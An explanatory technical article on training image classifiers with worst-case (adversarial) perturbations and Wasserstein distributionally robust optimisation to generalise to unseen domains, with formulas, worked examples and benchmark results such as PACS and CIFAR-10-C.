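# Worst-case perturbations of training data as a stand-in for unseen domains

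## What does it mean to imitate unseen data by perturbing training data?

Training on worst-case perturbations is a way to prepare a machine-learning model for data its builders cannot collect. The builders take the examples they have, change each one in the way that most increases the current model's error, and train on the changed copies as if they came from a new source. The technique comes from research on defending image classifiers against deliberate tampering, and most of the evidence on it still concerns images.

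Suppose a classifier must name the object in a picture, choosing among dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. Its builders have only photographs to train on, but it will later receive sketches. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced a dataset called PACS for cases like this, because photographs are plentiful and sketches are scarce. *Learning to Diversify for Single Domain Generalization* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) tested AlexNet, an early image network already trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. After further training on the PACS photographs alone, the network labelled 42.02% of the sketches correctly, compared with about 14% for blind guessing. Adding worst-case perturbations, by a method proposed in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues,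 2018), raised the figure to 48.26%, though the network still mislabelled more than half of the sketches.

Large pretrained models still have difficulty with a new kind of image when their training data contain nothing like it. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports an average of 98.59% on PACS for a simple classifier on top of CLIP, but CLIP learned from images and captions gathered across the web, which is full of sketches. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) filtered a web collection down to 57 million natural images and trained CLIP on those from scratch. The resulting model scored 17.81% on test sets of sketches, paintings and other renditions. When they replaced 13 million of the natural images with renditions, the score rose to 40.78%, while accuracy on natural images barely changed. Much of CLIP's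 success with sketches therefore comes from having similar pictures in its training data.

A *domain* is a source of data with its own distribution, such as photographs, sketches or one hospital's scans. The *source domain* supplies the training data. The *target domain* is the one the model meets in use, and here it contributes nothing to training. Any difference between the two distributions is a *domain shift*. *Standard training*, which textbooks call empirical risk minimisation, picks the model weights $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss on the $N$ unaltered training examples:

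$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label, and the loss $L$ is large when the model gives the right label a low probability. If the average loss is low, the builders can expect a similarly low loss on more data from the source domain, but not necessarily on sketches.

### New appearance and broken correlations

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the features that determine an input's label (core features) from those that do not, and describes two separate ways that domains can differ in the latter, irrelevant features. Colour, for example, does not determine whether something is an aeroplane. *Diversity shift* occurs when irrelevant features appear in one domain but never in the other, as the texture of a photograph is missing from a pencil sketch. *Correlation shift* occurs when both domains contain the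 same irrelevant features but these go with different labels. The standard example is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, where colour is closely associated with the label in training and the association flips at test time. Colour is then a *spurious feature*, meaning that it accompanies the label in the training data without determining it.

Ye and colleagues put numbers on both. Write $p$ for the source distribution and $q$ for the target, let $\mathcal{S}$ be the irrelevant features that occur in only one domain, and let $\mathcal{T}$ be those that occur in both. Then

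$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac12\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac12\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

and each quantity lies between 0 and 1. To see how they behave, imagine a two-label task in which half the images are red and half green in both domains. Red goes with label 1 in 90% of source images and 10% of target images, and green the other way round. No colour is new, so $D_{\text{div}}$ is 0. For each colour the label probabilities differ by 0.8 twice over, which makes $D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac12(0.5\times1.6+0.5\times1.6) = 0.8$. If instead every source image had photographic texture and every target image had none, $D_{\text{div}}$ would be 1 and $D_{\text{cor}}$ would be 0.

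*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) treats diversity shift as a generalisation of *covariate shift*, an older term for a change in the inputs that leaves the probability of each label given the input unchanged. Real datasets can mix diversity shift and correlation shift. Ye and colleagues estimate that ImageNet-V2, a re-collected ImageNet test set that looks just like the original, has a non-trivial amount of correlation shift.

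This distinction matters for perturbation methods because a perturbation changes the picture and keeps the label, so it most directly produces new appearances. Success on new appearances is weak evidence that a method can handle broken correlations. When Ye and colleagues compared training algorithms on both groups of datasets, most beat standard training on at most one group.

### Worst-case perturbations and adversarial training

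Neural networks tolerate a fair amount of random noise, but *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) explains that for virtually any image a network classifies correctly, some tiny, carefully chosen change will flip the answer. The *worst-case perturbation* of an input $x$ is the change $\delta$, within a set limit, that raises the loss most. The limit is called the *perturbation radius* $\varepsilon$, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel value may move by more than $\varepsilon$, though all of them may move at once. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squared changes must stay below $\varepsilon$, so a large change to a few pixels can count as much as a slight change to many. Radii under the two norms are not comparable. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels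 has 3,072 values, and moving each of them by 8/255 is a change of about 0.03 under the $\ell_\infty$ norm but about 1.74 under the $\ell_2$ norm.

*Adversarial training* puts the worst case inside the training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form now in general use:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

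The inner maximisation finds the version of each example with the highest loss under the current weights. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower that loss. In practice, the two steps alternate. The training loop perturbs a batch of images, takes one ordinary training step on the perturbed batch, and then perturbs the next batch against the updated model.

For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It treats the loss as a straight line near $x$. Each pixel then contributes its own change times its own slope, and the total is largest when every pixel moves the full distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its slope:

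$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

A three-pixel image with true label 1 illustrates the arithmetic. The model is a logistic regression with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and offset −1, and it predicts label 1 when the score is positive. The perturbation radius is 0.1.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Model weight | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
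| Slope of the loss | −0.90 | +0.45 | −0.23 |
| FGSM change | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Value after | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Before the step, the score is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, so the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.55, for a loss of 0.598. After the step, the score is 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.35 − 1 = −0.15. The probability falls to 0.46, the loss rises to 0.771, and the model predicts the wrong label. Random changes of the same size would do much less. Only two of the eight ways to move the three pixels up or down by 0.1 flip the label.

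The difference grows with the number of pixels, because random changes largely cancel while chosen ones add up. With 3,072 equal weights, the worst-case change in the score is about 55 times the typical random one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM at a radius of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

In logistic regression the FGSM step is exactly the worst case. In a deep network the slopes change as the image moves, and one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the slopes each time, and after each step moves the image back inside the permitted set (the projection, written $\Pi$):

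$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of five test images per dataset. The runs ended at different perturbations but very similar losses, which suggests that PGD comes close to the highest loss any gradient-based search can find. Adversarial training takes more computing time than standard training. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, estimate that single-step training takes about twice as long, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues mention factors of up to fifty for adversarial training in general. Single-step training can also fail, producing a model that resists FGSM but not PGD, although at small radii it works as well as training with PGD.

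### From threat to stand-in

In security work, the permitted perturbations are the changes an attacker can make. If an attacker can alter each pixel by up to 8/255, the defender trains against exactly those alterations, and a low worst-case loss means by definition that none of them fools the model. The radius is the limit on what the attacker can change, and a tester can check the defence by attacking the model.

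For unseen domains, the same mathematics serves another purpose. The perturbation stands in for a change that nobody can sample, such as the change from photographs to sketches, even though slightly altering a photograph's pixels does not produce a sketch. Volpi and colleagues describe their perturbed examples as coming from a "fictitious target domain". Mądry's guarantee covers only the permitted set of perturbations, and a real target domain will usually lie outside it, unless one redefines the set in terms of whole distributions. The radius also loses its natural meaning, because the size of the coming shift is unknown in advance. Volpi and colleagues point this out and train several models at different perturbation strengths as a hedge.

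Using worst-case perturbations to imitate unseen data assumes that the features most easily upset by a small adversarial change are also the ones a new domain will disturb. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that this is an unusual way to extend a dataset. People normally add changes they expect to meet at test time, such as shifted images, whereas adversarial examples are unlikely to occur naturally and are useful because they expose flaws in what the model has learned. Training on them can also help with changes outside the permitted set. Kireev and colleagues found that a well-chosen radius improved performance on images with noise, blur and similar damage, even though such damage moves an image much further than the radii used in training.

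Three neighbouring techniques start from different resources:

- Random augmentation applies crops, flips or noise without consulting the model, and so lowers the average loss over those changes where adversarial training lowers the highest.
- Domain randomisation renders many random variants of a simulated scene in the hope that the real world will look like one more variant, which requires a simulator.
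- Domain adaptation trains on examples from the target domain, usually without labels, and is therefore unavailable when no sketch exists.

### The recurring test sets

A handful of datasets carry most of the evidence.

- **CIFAR-10-C** applies 15 kinds of synthetic damage (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression), each at five severities, to the small test images of CIFAR-10, which show ten kinds of object.
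- **ImageNet-C** does the same to the ImageNet validation photographs; Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), who made both sets for *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, ask researchers not to train on the corruptions.
- **The digit sets** pair training on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST with tests on MNIST-M (coloured backgrounds), SVHN (house numbers), SYN (computer-generated digits) and USPS (postal codes).
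- **PACS** holds 9,991 images of the seven classes above in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.
- **Office-Home**, which Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, shows everyday objects in four domains: art, clipart, product pictures and real-world photographs.

Ye and colleagues class PACS and Office-Home as dominated by diversity shift, so neither says much about broken correlations.

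Scores on the same test set are often not comparable. On CIFAR-10-C, standard training reaches 54.08% accuracy in Wang and colleagues' tests and 74.6% in Kireev and colleagues'. The two use different networks, and Wang and colleagues test only at the highest severity, while Kireev and colleagues average over all five. On PACS, the main thing to check is how many domains were used for training. Many papers train on three and test on the fourth, which is much easier than training on photographs alone. Wang and colleagues report results in both settings for Volpi's method with AlexNet. Its accuracy on sketches is 48.26% when trained only on photographs and 60.40% when paintings and cartoons are added.

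## Why would training on worst-case perturbations protect against a distribution never seen?

The usual argument is that a model which does well on the worst distribution in a set does at least as well on every other distribution in it, including ones nobody has sampled. The builders assume that the target domain lies within some distance $\rho$ of the source domain. They then look for the weights that give the lowest expected loss on the worst distribution within that distance. This is *distributionally robust optimisation*:

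$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here $P_0$ is the source distribution, $D$ measures the distance between two distributions, and sup means the largest value. If the target is in the set, its expected loss cannot exceed the worst case, even if little is known about the target. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives two conditions for this guarantee to be useful: the set must cover the test distributions of interest, and it must not be overly pessimistic. With a large enough set, the model with the lowest worst-case loss ignores the picture and gives every class the same probability.

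### Reweighting examples or moving them

The choice of $D$ determines which distributions the set contains. The *f-divergences*, of which the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the best known, compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same points. Suppose the source consists of four photographs with equal weight and losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. A KL set includes distributions that give the fourth photograph more weight, so the mean loss can rise from 0.65 towards 2.0. It never includes a distribution that gives any weight to a fifth image, such as a sketch, because the divergence would be infinite. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) gives this as the reason such sets cannot describe adversarial examples, which are by definition new inputs.

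The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass has to travel. A transport plan $M$ specifies how much mass goes from each point of one distribution to each point of the other. If $c$ is the cost of moving one unit of mass, the distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_c(P,P_0) = \inf_{M} \; \mathbb{E}_{(z,z_0)\sim M}\big[c(z,z_0)\big]$$

For example, let half the source mass sit at 0 and half at 10, and half the target mass at 1 and half at 12. The transport plan that moves mass the least sends 0 to 1 and 10 to 12, for an average distance of 1.5. The two distributions have no point in common, so their KL divergence is infinite. A Wasserstein set around a collection of photographs therefore includes distributions with images outside the collection, provided those images are close enough to the photographs in it.

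KL divergence and Wasserstein distance also react differently to outliers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023) compares them on a toy problem with 51 possible values between 0 and 10. Both gave valid upper bounds on the cost under a shifted distribution. When a high-cost outlier was added to the training data, the KL bound rose substantially even though the true expected cost had not changed, while the Wasserstein bound held steady.

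### From a distribution to single examples

A search over every distribution within $\rho$ looks hopeless, since there are infinitely many and each can put its mass anywhere. Duality turns it into a separate search around each example. Choose any multiplier $\gamma \ge 0$ and treat it as the price of one unit of transport. The *robust surrogate loss* of an example $(x_0,y)$ is the highest loss reachable from it, net of that price:

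$$\phi_\gamma(\theta,x_0,y) = \sup_x \big\{L(\theta,x,y) - \gamma\, c(x,x_0)\big\}$$

For any distribution $P$ in the set, with $M$ its cheapest transport plan,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[L] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P[L] + \gamma\big(\rho - W_c(P,P_0)\big) \;=\; \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_M\big[L(\theta,x,y)-\gamma c(x,x_0)\big] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\phi_\gamma\big]$$

The first inequality holds because $P$ is within the budget, and the second because $\phi_\gamma$ is the largest value the bracket can take. So every $\gamma$ yields an upper bound on the worst case. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved that the best choice of $\gamma$ makes the bound exact:

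$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P[L] \;=\; \inf_{\gamma\ge 0} \big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma]\big\}$$

They wanted to know how wrong an insurer's estimated probability of ruin could be if its model of claims was slightly off. Their theorem also shows that the worst distribution, where one exists, comes from moving each $x_0$ to a point that maximises $L - \gamma c$. If the best $\gamma$ is positive, the moves use the whole budget. If it is zero, the budget is large enough to move all the mass to the inputs with the highest loss.

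Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, made this into a training method by fixing $\gamma$ and letting $\rho$ follow from it:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_P \big\{\mathbb{E}_P[L] - \gamma\, W_c(P,P_0)\big\} \;=\; \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

The training loop is the same as in adversarial training, except that the perturbation comes from gradient ascent on $L - \gamma c$ (15 steps in the experiments), with no fixed limit on its size. The average cost $c$ of the perturbations is the radius $\hat\rho$ that training has achieved. For classification, changing a label has infinite cost, so only the inputs move. The method took five to ten times as long as standard training. The perturbed examples come from a map that sends each original to its worst neighbour, and *Generative models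 for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) treats that map as a generator of new data.

Sinha and colleagues also tested a change of environment. They trained a program in simulation to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps, and perturbed the next state during training. When they doubled the pole's mass, the ordinary program lasted 150.1 steps on average and the robustly trained one 334.0. When they made gravity five times as strong, the averages were 189.8 and 398.5. This success may not carry over to images, because the state of a cart and pole has only a few numbers, and a change of mass or gravity acts directly on how those numbers evolve.

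### An average limit and a limit on every example

Mądry's form of adversarial training gives each example the same radius $\varepsilon$. The Wasserstein set limits only how far examples move on average, so some can move far if others stay put. For example, four correctly classified images might lie at distances 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 from the nearest input that the model gets wrong. A limit of 0.375 on each image leaves all four correct. If the limit applies to the average distance instead, the images can move a total of 1.5, which is just enough to push the first two over the boundary and raise the error rate to 50%.

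Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, measured the difference on a CIFAR-10 network that labels 84.59% of unaltered test images correctly. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 on every image, the strongest attack they tried reduced accuracy to 55.54%. Accuracy fell to 25.19% when the same limit applied only to the root-mean-square size of the perturbations over the whole test set, and to 12.89% when it applied only to their mean size. A guarantee over all distributions within a Wasserstein radius is therefore much stronger than a guarantee against perturbations of the same radius on each image.

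The two versions belong to one family. Birrell and Shen write the fixed radius as a transport cost that is zero up to $\varepsilon$ and infinite beyond it. For a broad class of costs including this one, they show that the lowest worst-case loss computed on a training sample approaches the lowest worst-case loss for the source distribution as the sample grows. Their theorem requires that the loss change at a bounded rate as the input moves and that the model class not be too complex for the sample. It concerns sampling error around the source and covers the target only if the target already lies within the radius.

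Sinha and colleagues had proved a related certificate. For every $\rho$ at once, the worst-case loss over the source distribution is at most the sum of $\gamma\rho$, the average surrogate loss on the training data, and a sampling term. The first two terms are easy to compute when $\gamma$ is large. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling term can become prohibitively large for deep networks, and they leave it out when they plot the certificate.

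### A worked example

For a loss that is linear in a single feature, $L = 2x$, with cost $c = \tfrac12(x-x_0)^2$ and radius $\rho = 0.5$, the surrogate loss $\phi_\gamma$ is the maximum over $x$ of $2x - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}(x-x_0)^2$. The maximum is at $x = x_0 + 2/\gamma$, so $\phi_\gamma = 2x_0 + 2/\gamma$. The dual bound on the rise in mean loss is therefore $0.5\gamma + 2/\gamma$.

| Multiplier $\gamma$ | Distance each point moves | Average transport cost | Upper bound on the rise in mean loss |
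|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 2.5 |

The bound is lowest at $\gamma = 2$, where every point moves by 1. These moves use exactly the permitted 0.5 and raise the mean loss by 2, so the bound is exact. With $\gamma = 1$ the moves exceed the limit, and with $\gamma = 4$ they leave most of it unused. Because the slope is the same everywhere, all points move equally far, and a fixed radius of $\varepsilon = 1$ would give the same answer. The two answers would differ if the slope of the loss varied between points.

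Now suppose the target domain is the source shifted by 3 in the harmful direction. Covering this shift requires a budget of 4.5, nine times the current one, and the mean loss rises by 6, whereas the guarantee allowed for 2. The builders could set $\rho = 4.5$, with $\gamma = 2/3$, but they would then have to train for a rise of 6 even if it never occurred. Alternatively, they can keep $\gamma = 2$ and compute the certificate at $\rho = 4.5$. That bound is valid but loose, since it allows for a rise of 10.

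A shift of 3 in the other direction is just as far outside the set but lowers the loss by 6, so distance from the source does not by itself make a target difficult.

### From robustness on inputs to nearby distributions

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, proved a version of the argument for ordinary adversarial training (OOD stands for "out of distribution"). Their premise concerns a trained model, however its builders obtained it. Suppose that moving the inputs by up to $2\rho$ in any pixel changes the loss by at most $\kappa$, on average over the $N$ training examples. Take all distributions that one can reach by moving no input further than $\rho$. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the worst expected loss among them differs from the training loss by at most

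$$\kappa + M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{\,2D/\rho^2+1}\log 2 + 2\log(1/\eta)}{N}}$$

where $d$ is the number of input values, $M$ is an upper limit on the loss, and $D$ is the largest $\ell_1$ distance between two possible inputs. The proof needs bounded inputs and a bounded, differentiable loss. Unlike the sampling term in Sinha's certificate, the bound does not grow with the size of the network.

A second theorem shows that adversarial training reaches such a model, but only under stronger assumptions. Every stationary point of the training objective must be a global minimum, and within the perturbation radius the loss must curve downwards around a single peak. It must also be possible to bring the worst-case loss close to zero.

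The bound gives no usable number for real images. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a CIFAR-10 image has $d = 3{,}072$, and $D$ can be almost as large. At $\rho = 8/255$ the exponent $2D/\rho^2+1$ is then about 6.2 million, far too large for 50,000 training images to offset. Even at $\rho = 1$, enough to turn any image into any other, the exponent is still 6,145. Yi and colleagues say that the bound becomes vacuous at large radii and does not apply to distant data. Their example is ImageNet-R, a test set of cartoons, paintings and other renditions, where most pixels differ from those of a photograph. The bound still supports the qualitative prediction that models less sensitive to input perturbations should do better on data close to the training data.

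Their image tests mostly agree with it. They trained a ResNet-34, a standard image network, and tested it on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. Average accuracy was 57.75% after standard training, 71.00% after adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ radius and 73.78% with an $\ell_\infty$ radius. The effect varied widely by type of corruption. With the $\ell_\infty$ radius, accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 34.75% to 80.18%, while accuracy in fog fell from 67.03% to 41.00%. On ImageNet-C, average accuracy rose from 14.97% to 36.26% with an $\ell_2$ radius, but the size of that gain should be read with some caution because 14.97% is oddly low for a network that scores 74% on clean photographs. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C first rose and then fell as the radius grew, which Yi and colleagues attribute to the loss of accuracy on clean images.

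The language tests used real new domains and perturbed the vectors that represent words in BERT, a pretrained language model. Training with these perturbations raised accuracy from 90.06% to 91.50% for a model trained on short film reviews and tested on long ones. For a model trained on telephone conversations to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on letters rose from 82.45% to 84.07%. On a sentence-similarity task, the correlation with human ratings rose from 62.07 to 67.67 when the model moved from headlines to other news text, but fell from 84.12 to 83.11 when it moved from video captions to image captions. Most of these gains are small, and it is doubtful that the theorem explains them, since nothing shows that a letter lies within a small perturbation of a telephone call.

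### What training actually minimises

The argument so far assumes that training finds the worst case. For networks with ReLU activations, the most common kind, Sinha and colleagues show that finding worst-case perturbations is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They avoid this problem by using smooth activations and a large $\gamma$, which makes the penalty on perturbations steep. Subtracting a steep enough penalty from a smooth loss leaves a surface with one peak, which gradient ascent then finds. On MNIST, their main setting produced such a surface for 98% of the training digits. When they halved $\gamma$ to allow larger perturbations, more than 10% of the digits lacked such a surface, and they describe their method in that setting as a heuristic like the others.

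Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, argue that this remedy defeats its purpose on larger networks. The required $\gamma$ depends on how fast the slope of the loss can change, which is hard to bound. For AlexNet, even the known upper bounds on the slope itself reach about a million. A penalty large enough to be safe keeps the perturbed images so close to the originals that training is nearly the same as standard training. With a moderate penalty, ascent run separately from each example gets stuck on local peaks.

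They illustrate this with two points in a plane that climb to different peaks and cross paths on the way. Swapping their destinations would leave the set of perturbed points, and hence the loss, unchanged, but would cut the total squared distance from 36.6 to 28.0. The search has therefore used more of its budget than it needed and has not found the worst distribution. One of their remedies lets examples in a batch take each other's destinations. The other replaces the separate searches with a single learned map, built so that no such swap can reduce the total squared distance. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a suite of strong attacks, and CIFAR-10.1 and 10.2 are newly collected test sets of ordinary photographs.

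| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.12 | 0.20 | 87.12 | 83.14 | 81.92 |
| Same radius for every image | 90.05 | 50.26 | 80.28 | 76.81 | 79.89 |
| Penalty, separate ascent | 90.08 | 48.86 | 80.27 | 76.16 | 79.20 |
| Penalty, shared destinations | 91.39 | 54.47 | 82.23 | 78.45 | 83.23 |
| Penalty, single learned map | 91.41 | 57.71 | 82.56 | 80.12 | 82.77 |

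A better search for the worst case improved the results in every column relative to separate ascent, so poor approximation of the worst case partly explains why such training disappoints. It is not the full explanation, because every robust method still performed worse than standard training on both sets of newly collected photographs.

Users care about the error rate, but training minimises a substitute, usually cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label). Even an exact worst case would therefore be a worst case of the substitute, not of the error rate. Le and colleagues prove that ranking models by worst-case loss always agrees with ranking them by worst-case error only if the loss is a rescaled count of errors, plus a constant for each label. Cross-entropy doesn't have this form, so the two rankings can disagree.

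Worst-case loss and worst-case error can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose there are two labels, and model A gives the correct one a probability of 0.501 on every input within reach of the perturbations. Its worst-case loss is 0.691, and it makes no errors. For model B, perturbations can lower the correct label's probability to 0.499 on 90% of the examples, while the other 10% stay at 0.99. Model B has a lower worst-case loss, 0.627, but its worst-case error is 90%. Le and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur at every positive perturbation radius, and they also found them between pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks.

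The problem matters most when worst-case losses are high. Each misclassified example has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.693, so a worst-case mean loss of 0.07 limits the error rate to about 10%. For images and realistic radii, worst-case losses are rarely that low.

### Which targets the set contains

Because changing a label has infinite cost, no transport plan of finite cost can change the proportion of dogs in the data. A target domain with 51% dogs is therefore infinitely far from a source domain with 50%, even if the pictures in both come from the same camera.

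The method also assumes that each label stays correct after the input is perturbed. Sinha and colleagues perturbed a handwritten 8 until their model classified it as a 3, and found that such mistakes generally looked reasonable to the human eye. If the perturbed image really is a 3, training on it with the label 8 teaches the model something false, which limits how large the perturbation radius can be. And when the relationship between inputs and labels changes between domains, the perturbed copies still follow the old one. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), which studies this kind of change, cites evidence that distributionally robust methods, including Wasserstein ones, are ineffective against real shifts in tabular data.

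A formal guarantee also requires a large enough radius. *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) extends its bounds to shifted data only by choosing a radius that covers the distance between the training and test distributions. That distance is large for changes of visual style. If a sketch differed from a photograph by 0.4 in each of the 3,072 values of a small colour image, the $\ell_2$ distance between them would be about 22, while moving every value by 8/255 covers a distance of only 1.74.

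A set that does not contain the target distribution may still help. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) bounds the excess loss in the target domain. For standard training, the part of the bound due to the shift is the maximum slope of the loss times the distance between source and target. For distributionally robust training, the distance is measured from the target to the nearest distribution in the set, but the bound also includes a penalty that grows with the set's radius. In the worked example, with distance as the cost, standard training has a shift term of 2 × 3 = 6. A set of radius 1 reduces it to 2 × 2 = 4 but adds the penalty. Whether this lowers the bound overall depends on the size of the penalty, and a lower upper bound does not ensure a lower loss.

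This is a plausible explanation for the rise and fall that Yi and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10-C, although Li and colleagues simulated stock and ordering decisions, not images. Choosing the radius well requires some information about the size or direction of the shift. Li and colleagues note that without any such information, reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible.

A larger radius also admits more distributions that will never occur. Pixel distance is a poor guide to what is realistic. Shifting a striped picture sideways by a few pixels can change most of its values, while adding faint static to the whole picture moves it only a short distance. Training against everything in the set sacrifices accuracy for resistance to the static. *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift* (2024) reduces the number of unrealistic distributions by keeping only those that lie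 within two Wasserstein balls at once, each centred on a different estimate of the data. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) replaces the ball with a set shaped by the kinds of variation that matter in the application. For images, another option is to keep the ball but measure distance in the features a network has learned rather than in pixels.

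## How is a made-up domain built from a single source?

Volpi and colleagues used the worst-case objective to enlarge a dataset. They train a network for a while, perturb a copy of the data so that the network has a high loss on it, add the copy to the dataset and continue training. Each copy serves as a fictitious domain. They call this *adversarial data augmentation*, and much of the later work on training from a single domain builds on it.

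### The algorithm, step by step

1. Train the network for $T_{\min}$ ordinary gradient steps on the current dataset, which at first holds only the $n$ source examples.
2. Draw $n$ examples at random from the dataset.
3. Change each example by $T_{\max}$ steps of gradient ascent, starting from the example $x_0$ as drawn and keeping its label:
$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x\big\{L(\theta,x,y) - \gamma\,c_\theta(x,x_0)\big\}$$
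4. Append the $n$ changed examples to the dataset.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there have been $K$ rounds, then train on the enlarged dataset to the end.

The expression in step 3 is the penalised loss of Sinha and colleagues, where $\gamma$ again sets the penalty for moving an example. After $K$ rounds the dataset contains $(K+1)n$ examples, so starting with 10,000 digits and running two rounds gives 30,000.

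Sinha and colleagues perturb every batch against the current weights. This method instead keeps the perturbed copies in the dataset next to the originals, which saves a lot of computing, but the copies are not updated as the weights change. In the digit experiments, $T_{\min}$ is 100 and each batch holds 32 images, so the first copy is made after 3,200 images, less than a third of one pass through the data, and is a worst case for a barely trained network. But step 2 draws from the enlarged dataset, so a later round can start from an image that an earlier round has already moved, and small moves can add up.

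### Why measure distance in the last hidden layer?

The cost $c_\theta$ compares two images by their features. Let $z = f_\theta(x)$ be the output of the last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which the final layer computes the class scores. Then

$$c_\theta(x,x_0) = \tfrac12\,\|f_\theta(x)-f_\theta(x_0)\|_2^2$$

and changing a label again has infinite cost. Colouring a grey digit changes most of its pixel values, so a pixel distance would treat the coloured digit as remote, although it is plainly the same digit. Volpi and colleagues want such changes to be cheap. They rely on earlier findings that distances between the learned features of large networks tend to match differences in what pictures show.

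Measuring distance in feature space assumes that the features already separate content from style. But the features come from the network being trained, which has seen only the source domain. If it was trained on white digits against black backgrounds, its features may depend heavily on that contrast. A dark digit on a light background would then be far from its white-on-black version in feature space as well as in pixel space. The distance between two images also changes as training updates the network's weights.

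A further difficulty is that the loss depends on the image only through $z$, so two images with the same features have the same loss. A change of colour that left the features alone would not increase the feature distance, but it would not raise the loss either, and the gradient in step 3 has no component in that direction. The feature distance therefore allows a new style, but the loss does not steer the search towards one.

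In a test with one round and $\gamma = 10^4$, the feature distance gave better accuracy on unseen digit sets than the pixel distance. This is only modest support for the feature distance, because the same $\gamma$ corresponds to different strengths in the two spaces.

### A Newton step and a penalty

What one round does to an example can be worked out if the network can produce every possible $z$. Let $v$ be the slope of the loss with respect to $z$ at the starting point $z_0$, and let $d = z - z_0$ be the move. Treating the loss as a straight line near $z_0$, the search maximises

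$$L(z_0) + v^\top d - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|d\|^2$$

The maximum is at $d = v/\gamma$. Putting this back in gives the surrogate loss

$$\phi_\gamma \approx L(z_0) + \frac{\|v\|^2}{\gamma} - \frac{\|v\|^2}{2\gamma} = L(z_0) + \frac{\|v\|^2}{2\gamma}$$

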